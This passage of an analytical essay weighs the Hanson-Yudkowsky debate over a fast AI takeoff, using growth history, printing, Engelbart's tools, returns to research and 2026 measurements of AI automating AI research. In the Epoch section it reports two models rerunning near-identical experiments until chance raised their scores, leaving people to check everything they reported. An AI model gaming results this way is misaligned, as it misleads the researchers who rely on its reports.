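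Yudkowsky replied in November 2008 that he had never meant to derive such predictions. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. Yudkowsky's main objection was that population and output are poor measures of how fast a process is finding better designs. For example, a new kind of wolf that used 10 percent more energy to hunt 20 percent better would replace the old kind, but the same supply of prey would then support fewer wolves. Better weapons could also be a real advance and leave fewer people alive. Yudkowsky added that changes to the meta-level are rare, so most of what we see in history will be one ordinary invention leading to others. In his view, farming mattered mainly because it produced a hundred times as many brains, along with surpluses to support specialists.

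These objections to the measure are fair, but they leave Yudkowsky's theory with little support from the period for which there are data. Hanson had asked in June why anyone should worry that a future change to the meta-level will speed things up if past changes of that kind bear no relation to past speed-ups. In November he added that he could not see how Yudkowsky could have much confidence in his abstractions without some data to connect them to. Yudkowsky answered that this depended on what he used them for, since predicting a doubling time would take a much closer fit to the data than judging whether a smooth takeoff was likely.

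Another possible defence is that an invention that makes the growth rate keep rising would take even longer to notice than one that raises it once. If, for illustration, an invention raised the annual growth rate by a thousandth of a percentage point every year, output would be only about 5 percent higher after a century than it would otherwise have been, but nearly 150 times higher after a thousand years. Writing could have contributed to industry in this way, but it could not have caused farming, which came first. With delays this long, it is also hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

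### Printing and the growth of cities

Printing is a better test than writing because historians know when and where presses arrived. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, compared European cities that had a press by 1500 with cities that did not. Income figures are scarce, so Dittmar used population, which historians generally regard as a sign of a city's prosperity in this period. Before 1500, cities with early presses had grown no faster than similar cities without them, but between 1500 and 1600 they grew about 20 percentage points more.

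Printers might have chosen cities with good prospects. To account for this, Dittmar used distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg set up the first press around 1450. The alloy for making type was a trade secret that spread with craftsmen trained there, so cities nearer Mainz were more likely to get a press for reasons unconnected with their prospects. Using only the differences in press adoption explained by this distance, Dittmar estimated an advantage of 78 percentage points for cities with presses, but the margin of error is so wide that the true effect could be close to zero. Distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg gave no significant result.

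Printing probably helped cities grow through commerce. Presses produced hundreds of arithmetic books and merchants' manuals, which taught currency conversion, interest and bookkeeping. Because books were expensive to transport, much of the benefit stayed local. Dittmar and Seabold later found that cities that printed more business education material also grew faster. The advantage was very large in ports and statistically indistinguishable from zero in other cities, though only 16 of the ports in that comparison had early presses.

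The timing of the gain fits Hanson's account. In Dittmar's main comparison, cities with early presses had gained about 21 percent over similar cities by 1600, 30 percent by 1700 and 35 percent by 1800. Most of the gain came in the first century, so it looks more like a rise in level than a lasting rise in the growth rate. Economists have also found no sign of printing's effect in figures for whole economies.

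But a comparison between cities can't detect a benefit that reached all of them. If printed books helped specialists across Europe build on each other's work, growth would have risen in cities with and without presses, and the difference between them would not show it. The comparison could also overstate printing's effect. Cities of the time had more deaths than births and grew by attracting migrants, so printing cities may have grown partly by drawing people away from other places. Dittmar gives evidence that presses did not slow growth elsewhere, and assumes this in estimating that printing accounted for between 18 and 68 percent of European city growth in the sixteenth century.

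### Separate jumps or smooth acceleration

Many economists doubt that there were separate modes. The alternative is that growth sped up continuously as the world economy grew, because more people had more ideas. The usual equation is g = s × yᴮ, where g is the growth rate, y is the size of the economy and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is 1, doubling the economy doubles its growth rate. Any B above zero makes output infinite at a finite date, much as the self-improving engineer's ability explodes if each step gets harder, but not by enough to prevent it.

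*Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2000) found that population and output had grown faster than exponentially for most of known history, and put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that in De Long's data growth rates rise roughly in line with the size of the economy. Hanson tried a simple curve of this type and rejected it because its average error was 10 percent and it reached infinity in 2004. The comparison was not quite even, because his own models had eight adjustable numbers and a simple curve needs only two or three.

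David Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy in 2020, added random shocks to the smooth model. He estimated B at about 0.55 for the period since 10,000 BC, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a review by Ben Garfinkel, Roodman reported that this model does not fully account for the industrial revolution. When he fitted it to data up to 1700, it gave only about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as the actual 1820 figure. He was therefore open to the idea of jumps. He was also impressed by radiocarbon studies Garfinkel had collected, which suggest that farming brought distinct accelerations in several regions.

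Garfinkel, who was more sceptical of any neat curve, wrote in the same discussion that if growth did not accelerate smoothly, his best guess was that each era had been a hard-to-describe mess with a rough upper limit on its growth rate. Roodman thought the data so bad that elaborate statistics might be no better than verbal argument. The data are worse for output than for population, because most ancient output figures are population figures that De Long converted.

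Archaeology does not settle the matter either. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson notes that a sudden revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago would contradict his model, in which growth accelerates smoothly from about 100,000 to 5,000 years ago. He welcomed evidence that hunters had made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought, and that a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan already had many features of later villages. These findings count against a sudden revolution, but they fit continuous acceleration at least as well as they fit Hanson's modes.

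If growth was steady within each era, then writing, printing and thousands of other aids added up to a constant rate of growth, as Hanson says. If growth accelerated throughout, it has been slowly exploding for thousands of years without any change in human brains, and Hanson's examples of steady progress cover too little time to show it. This would support Yudkowsky's claim that returns to improvement are high. Even so, the acceleration happened across the whole world economy over millennia, and neither account includes a sudden jump in the size of the economy.

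### Engelbart's team

On 12 November 2008 Hanson asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, with tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to keep its improvements to itself, use each round of better tools to make the next, and emerge when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. He said such self-improvement loops are common but usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed world growth.

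The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart's attempt at self-augmentation, which he had already called a disappointment in 1996. Engelbart had proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking, and he understood in detail what such tools would look like. In 1968 his team demonstrated its tools, which by then included video conferencing, to a thousand computer professionals. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, without having become radically productive even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have saved the team. He argued that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

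Yudkowsky answered that the feedback loop was too weak. A word processor saves retyping, but the hard part of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments, which happens in the brain. Someone who expects better tools to make writers 20 percent more productive may be overestimating how much of the work is retyping. If the true share is a tenth of what they think, the gain is 2 percent.

Yudkowsky described this with k, which in a nuclear reactor is the average number of further atoms that each split atom causes to split. If each improvement in a team's tools leads to another one k times as large, and k is below 1, the total gain is 1/(1 − k) times the first improvement. A k of 0.1 adds only about 11 percent to the first gain, and a k of 0.5 doubles it. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's k was far below 1.

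Yudkowsky added a second reason, which is close to Hanson's. If a team produces 1 percent of the progress it relies on and becomes 50 percent more productive, that progress speeds up by only half a percent. Engelbart depended on chip makers, programmers and scientists elsewhere, and could not improve their work by improving his own. Yudkowsky noted that the mouse spread across the world, but as part of ordinary economic growth.

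Hanson and Yudkowsky largely agree about why Engelbart did not pull ahead. The case shows that a brilliant team with an early lead in very general tools can still depend on the work of outsiders. It is weaker evidence about an AI that could do that work itself, which Yudkowsky thought a concentrated takeoff would require. The numbers in Yudkowsky's explanation are illustrations. Nobody measured how much Engelbart's tools improved toolmaking, and because he lost funding, it is hard to know how far a longer effort would have got.

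### Who would capture the next leap

Hanson's growth modes suggest that growth could become much faster. If the next speed-up is as large as one of the last three, the doubling time in his preferred model falls to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The sum of four exponentials gives anything from 18 days to four years. Dividing the observed doubling time of 15 years by 150 gives about five weeks, so the prospect of very fast growth does not depend on the doubtful six-year figure. In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson (2000) announced a revision of the paper and said that it basically predicted a "singularity" within a century.

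As a possible cause of the next jump in growth, Hanson's growth paper mentions forecasts that computers will replace most human labour, and models in which the economy then doubles every year or faster. Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore disagree less about whether growth can speed up suddenly than about whether one small project could capture the gains. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI might improve itself in a basement and overtake the world within days. In Hanson's scenario, the shift to an economy that doubles every two weeks takes around five years, and at that rate the economy grows by about 10 percent in a weekend.

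History partly supports Hanson. The first form of life seems to have eliminated all its rivals, but the gains from farming and industry spread more widely. He attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily between groups, partly because they shared more standards. A company with a better product buys parts from other companies and sells to them, so its suppliers and customers gain as well.

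Faster growth makes this protection less certain, however. A one-month lead amounts to less than half a percent when the doubling time is 15 years, but more than a factor of four when it is two weeks. Yudkowsky similarly argued that races become less stable as a project does more of its own manufacturing and research, because each advantage then speeds up the search for the next. Leaks would have to speed up along with growth to keep the gains as widely spread as before.

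In *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), Hanson argued from a base rate. Over the last few million years, many dozens of factors affecting growth have appeared, disappeared or changed in importance, but overall growth has risen greatly, suddenly and lastingly only three times. He granted that an AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be a new factor and could help it improve. But most new factors do not transform growth, so the mere arrival of another is unlikely to. He thought the three exceptions came mainly from better ways to share innovations.

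If there were sixty such factors, the base rate would be one in twenty. Sixty is an invented figure, and the true number depends on what counts as a separate factor, which can't be settled from history. Hanson also allowed an exception for any factor that growth economics gives special reason to expect much from. By his own account, machines that could replace most human labour are such a factor, so the base rate counts more against a lone AI that rewrites itself than against a general leap in growth caused by AI.

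## Whether more and smarter researchers speed up research

Whether machines that replace researchers would cause a leap in growth depends on how much research speeds up when there are more researchers, or better ones. In a simple calculation from November 1996, Yudkowsky assumed that once computers do the research, each doubling of their power takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes two years, their power reaches infinity after four.

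Hanson replied the next day that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky still had to show that it would double every two years of the researchers' own time. In September 1998 he returned to a longer version on Yudkowsky's website and called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant it as an introduction and "illustration" of positive feedback, not a technical argument. He did not think the scenario plausible as it stood, because nothing justified extending the doublings forever and the calculation left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any gain in intelligence beyond speed. He had wanted to show that even machines no cleverer than people would make progress depart from the human trend.

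### Grunge work and headcounts

Hanson had given a reason for doubting this in September 1996, in the thread about superintelligences and space. He was not convinced that the pace of progress in computers depended much on the researchers' IQ. If it did, he argued, companies would pay a higher premium for clever researchers, and if it depended on the number of researchers, companies would hire many more. He thought that good ideas were plentiful, that the big expense was the "grunge work" of trying them out, and that the amount of this work done depended on the size of the world market for computers. He expected uploads and AIs to raise the growth rate, but without a sudden burst of ever-faster growth.

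The argument from hiring is weak. A company stops hiring when the next researcher would cost more than they bring in, but much of the benefit of research goes to competitors and customers. More researchers could therefore speed up progress a good deal even if no single company would profit from hiring them. An AI that did the same work for much less money would also change that calculation. The point about grunge work has held up better, and it comes up again below in the dispute over computing power for experiments.

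In 1998 Hanson asked whose thinking was supposed to drive the doublings in computer hardware performance. If it was all of humanity's, the theory had to explain why hardware did not improve at all for most of history while the population grew, and why doubling times had not changed to match the tripling of the population since 1930. If only the people working on chips counted, doubling times had not shortened in proportion to their number. Hanson doubted that doubling the number of researchers the following year would halve the doubling time, and asked whether anyone had figures.

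Finney had argued earlier that computers did too small a share of the world's thinking to affect growth. He suspected that primitive simulation tools make little difference below some threshold. Sullivan thought it was wrong to compare computers with total human thought, since most of that goes into things like seeing, talking and dealing with office politics. He wanted to compare the thought an engineer can give to chip design with the power of the chips that engineer is using.

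By that measure, computers were already a large part of chip research. Even so, Yudkowsky guessed in *sustained strong recursion* that giving Intel's engineers much older or much newer computers would only change the doubling time from eighteen months to nineteen or seventeen. He did not think a lack of computing power was holding them back. If he was right, the steadiness of Moore's law shows that better tools did little to speed up human engineers, but not what would happen if machines took over the engineers' own work.

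### What Moore's law cost

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, 2020) provided the figures Hanson had wanted 22 years earlier. It compared the pace of Moore's law with the research behind it. The paper divided spending on chip research by the wage of a highly skilled worker to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years.

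This confirms what Hanson said in 1998. Engineers' tasks did get harder, and the industry kept up the pace only by putting in far more work. But the same figures fit poorly with the conclusion he drew. Over those 43 years the transistor count doubled about 21 times, while annual research effort doubled a little over four times. Each doubling of the transistor count therefore needed about 14 percent more research than the one before. In the example of the engineer who gets 1 percent smarter at each step, difficulty has to rise as fast as ability to prevent an explosion. By that standard, with transistor count as the measure of ability, each doubling would have needed twice as much research as the one before.

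If we put this into Yudkowsky's calculation, the first doubling still takes two years. The second needs 14 percent more work from researchers who are twice as fast, so it takes about 14 months, and the third takes about eight. With difficulty rising as Hanson described, at the rate Bloom and colleagues measured, the calculation reaches infinity after four years and eight months instead of four years, a delay of only eight months.

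Moore's law stayed steady because the number of researchers did not depend on the number of transistors. Companies hired researchers as fast as budgets and universities allowed, and research effort grew by about 7 percent a year. The record shows how much harder the work became, but it includes no period in which the chips themselves served as the research workforce.

Treating the result as a forecast would be a mistake. As Hanson said in 1996, a chip with twice as many transistors does not amount to a researcher who does twice as much. New chips also need factories, which take years to build however quickly someone finishes the design. AI software avoids this delay because a better program can run on existing machines the same day, but improving it may get harder at a quite different rate than improving chips does.

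### When the loop speeds up

Economists summarise this kind of evidence as returns to research, the number of times a technology's performance doubles each time the total research effort put into it doubles. For chips the number is about five, assuming total effort grew about as fast as annual effort.

If 100 researcher-years have gone into a technology, doubling the total takes another 100, the next doubling takes 200, and the one after that takes 400. Suppose AI now does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and an AI that performs twice as well does research twice as fast. Returns are the number of times performance doubles for each doubling of total effort. If returns are one, the work and the AI's speed both double each time, so every doubling of effort takes equally long. If returns are two, performance quadruples while the work only doubles, so each doubling of effort takes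 half as long as the last. If returns are below one, the work grows faster than the AI's speed, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

Performance is A = Rʳ, where R is total effort and r is the returns to effort. AI researchers add to R at a rate proportional to A, so the growth rate of R is proportional to Rʳ⁻¹. That growth rate rises with R only if r is greater than one. The table assumes that the first doubling of performance takes a year.

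| Returns | First doubling (months) | Second | Third | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12 | 34 | 96 | Growth rate keeps falling |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.7 | 9.5 | Infinite by month 110 |
| 3.6 | 12 | 7.3 | 4.4 | Infinite by month 31 |
| 5 (chips) | 12 | 6.9 | 4.0 | Infinite by month 28 |
| No rise in difficulty (Yudkowsky, 1996) | 12 | 6 | 3 | Infinite by month 24 |

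The report *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion*, from the research group Forethought, applies this model to AI. It weighs the feedback from AI doing research against researchers' tendency to make the easiest improvements first, which was Hanson's point in 1998. To estimate the returns, it compares the recent pace of software progress in several areas of computing with the growing research effort behind it. In a 2025 follow-up for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central figure of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The central figure is just above the threshold, but the range includes both a process that slows to a halt and one nearly as explosive as the figures for chips imply.

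That range is wide because researchers have measured so little. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are now the best way to improve the evidence. I think they are right that more modelling won't help much.

 

### Computing power for experiments

In the derivation, progress depends only on thinking. But AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas, and better software does not increase the number of chips. If every idea needs a large experiment, a million brilliant AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for computers. These experiments are a form of what Hanson calls grunge work, with computing power as the main expense.

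People who expect an explosion reply that better software gets more out of the same chips. A more efficient training method reduces the computing power needed for the next experiment, and a better researcher needs fewer experiments to find what works. The dispute therefore depends on how easily thinking can replace computing power. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model implied that companies could replace one with the other quite easily. A second model, in which experiments had to grow along with the largest AI systems, implied that they could hardly do so at all. The feedback would be able to continue under the first result but not the second, and four companies are too few to determine which is right.

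Training is another constraint, because a company may have to train each new model from scratch before that model can help build the next. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* lists this along with diminishing returns and expensive experiments, and concludes that none of these obstacles is decisive. That seems a fair summary of what people know, though several of them together could still make the process slow.

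### What AI can do in AI research

By late 2026 there was direct evidence as well as models. Most of it measures AI's ability to complete research tasks, which is easy to confuse with the pace of research.

Epoch AI tested whether a model could make a discovery from start to finish. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe giving two models 3,000 hours each on specialised chips and asking them to invent a training method. Epoch compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced better scores, so people had to check everything the models reported.

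Newer models whose training data probably included the human method also failed to match its results. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks, which fits Hanson's view that much of the expense lies in carrying them out. But this was a single task, and they note that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

AI does much better on shorter tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates vary widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent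 of those that involved writing code for running models.

The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks. These are mostly software tasks with answers that a computer can check. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even with ability rising this quickly, research could still move slowly if it has to wait for tasks that need judgment.

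### How fast the research goes

*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Experiments per researcher had reached a record, but the company had also acquired much more computing power. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures of activity, because the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more and more of researchers' time. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

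The best evidence on pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they were confident that faster growth in training compute did not account for the change, and they tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

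The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. The measure is also an index built from test scores, so it has the same weakness as IQ.

Even if the figure of two is right, we can't infer from it whether returns are above one, because a single year at double speed is consistent with either a one-time gain or continuing acceleration. Suppose AI doubled the amount of research a company did and then stopped improving. The rate of progress would double at first and then drift back towards its old level as improvements got harder, leaving the technology more advanced than before. This is the one-time gain Hanson described in 1998. If better models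 instead keep adding to the research, and returns are high enough, the rate keeps rising.

The forecast in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, depends on whether the acceleration compounds. If it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. This counts against Hanson's expectation that self-improvement loops soon run out. However, the evidence comes from one company over about a year, and the chip industry kept up its pace for decades while its research got steadily harder.

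### Hanson's view since 2019

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, Hanson said human-level AI was probably at least a century away. He based this on the view that innovation is not very "lumpy", meaning that little of it comes in big steps. Citations are spread across many papers in every academic field, and the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. He allowed that AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the best human players of the board game Go, was a lump, but no bigger than others in seventy years of computing. He said examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his mind.

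Hanson's estimate of a century now looks far too long. His argument that progress comes in many small steps rather than a few large lumps has held up better, because a time horizon that doubles every few months is fast progress but not a single jump. His evidence about the size of the steps was little help in predicting how soon they would add up.

Hanson returned to the question in *Foom Update*, a 2022 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He defined foom as a single, initially weak system improving itself within days or weeks until it surpasses all other people and computers combined. Recent AI systems had impressed him, but he observed that they had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement" and that the best were not much better than the second and third best. He still considered foom possible but unlikely.

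A reader commenting on the post suggested that a "human-assisted" foom might already be happening, since better AI tools were making it easier for people to improve AI. Hanson's definition requires one system to do the work by itself, so it excludes this. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic is human-assisted. People choose the direction, AI does a growing share of the work, and each model helps build the next.
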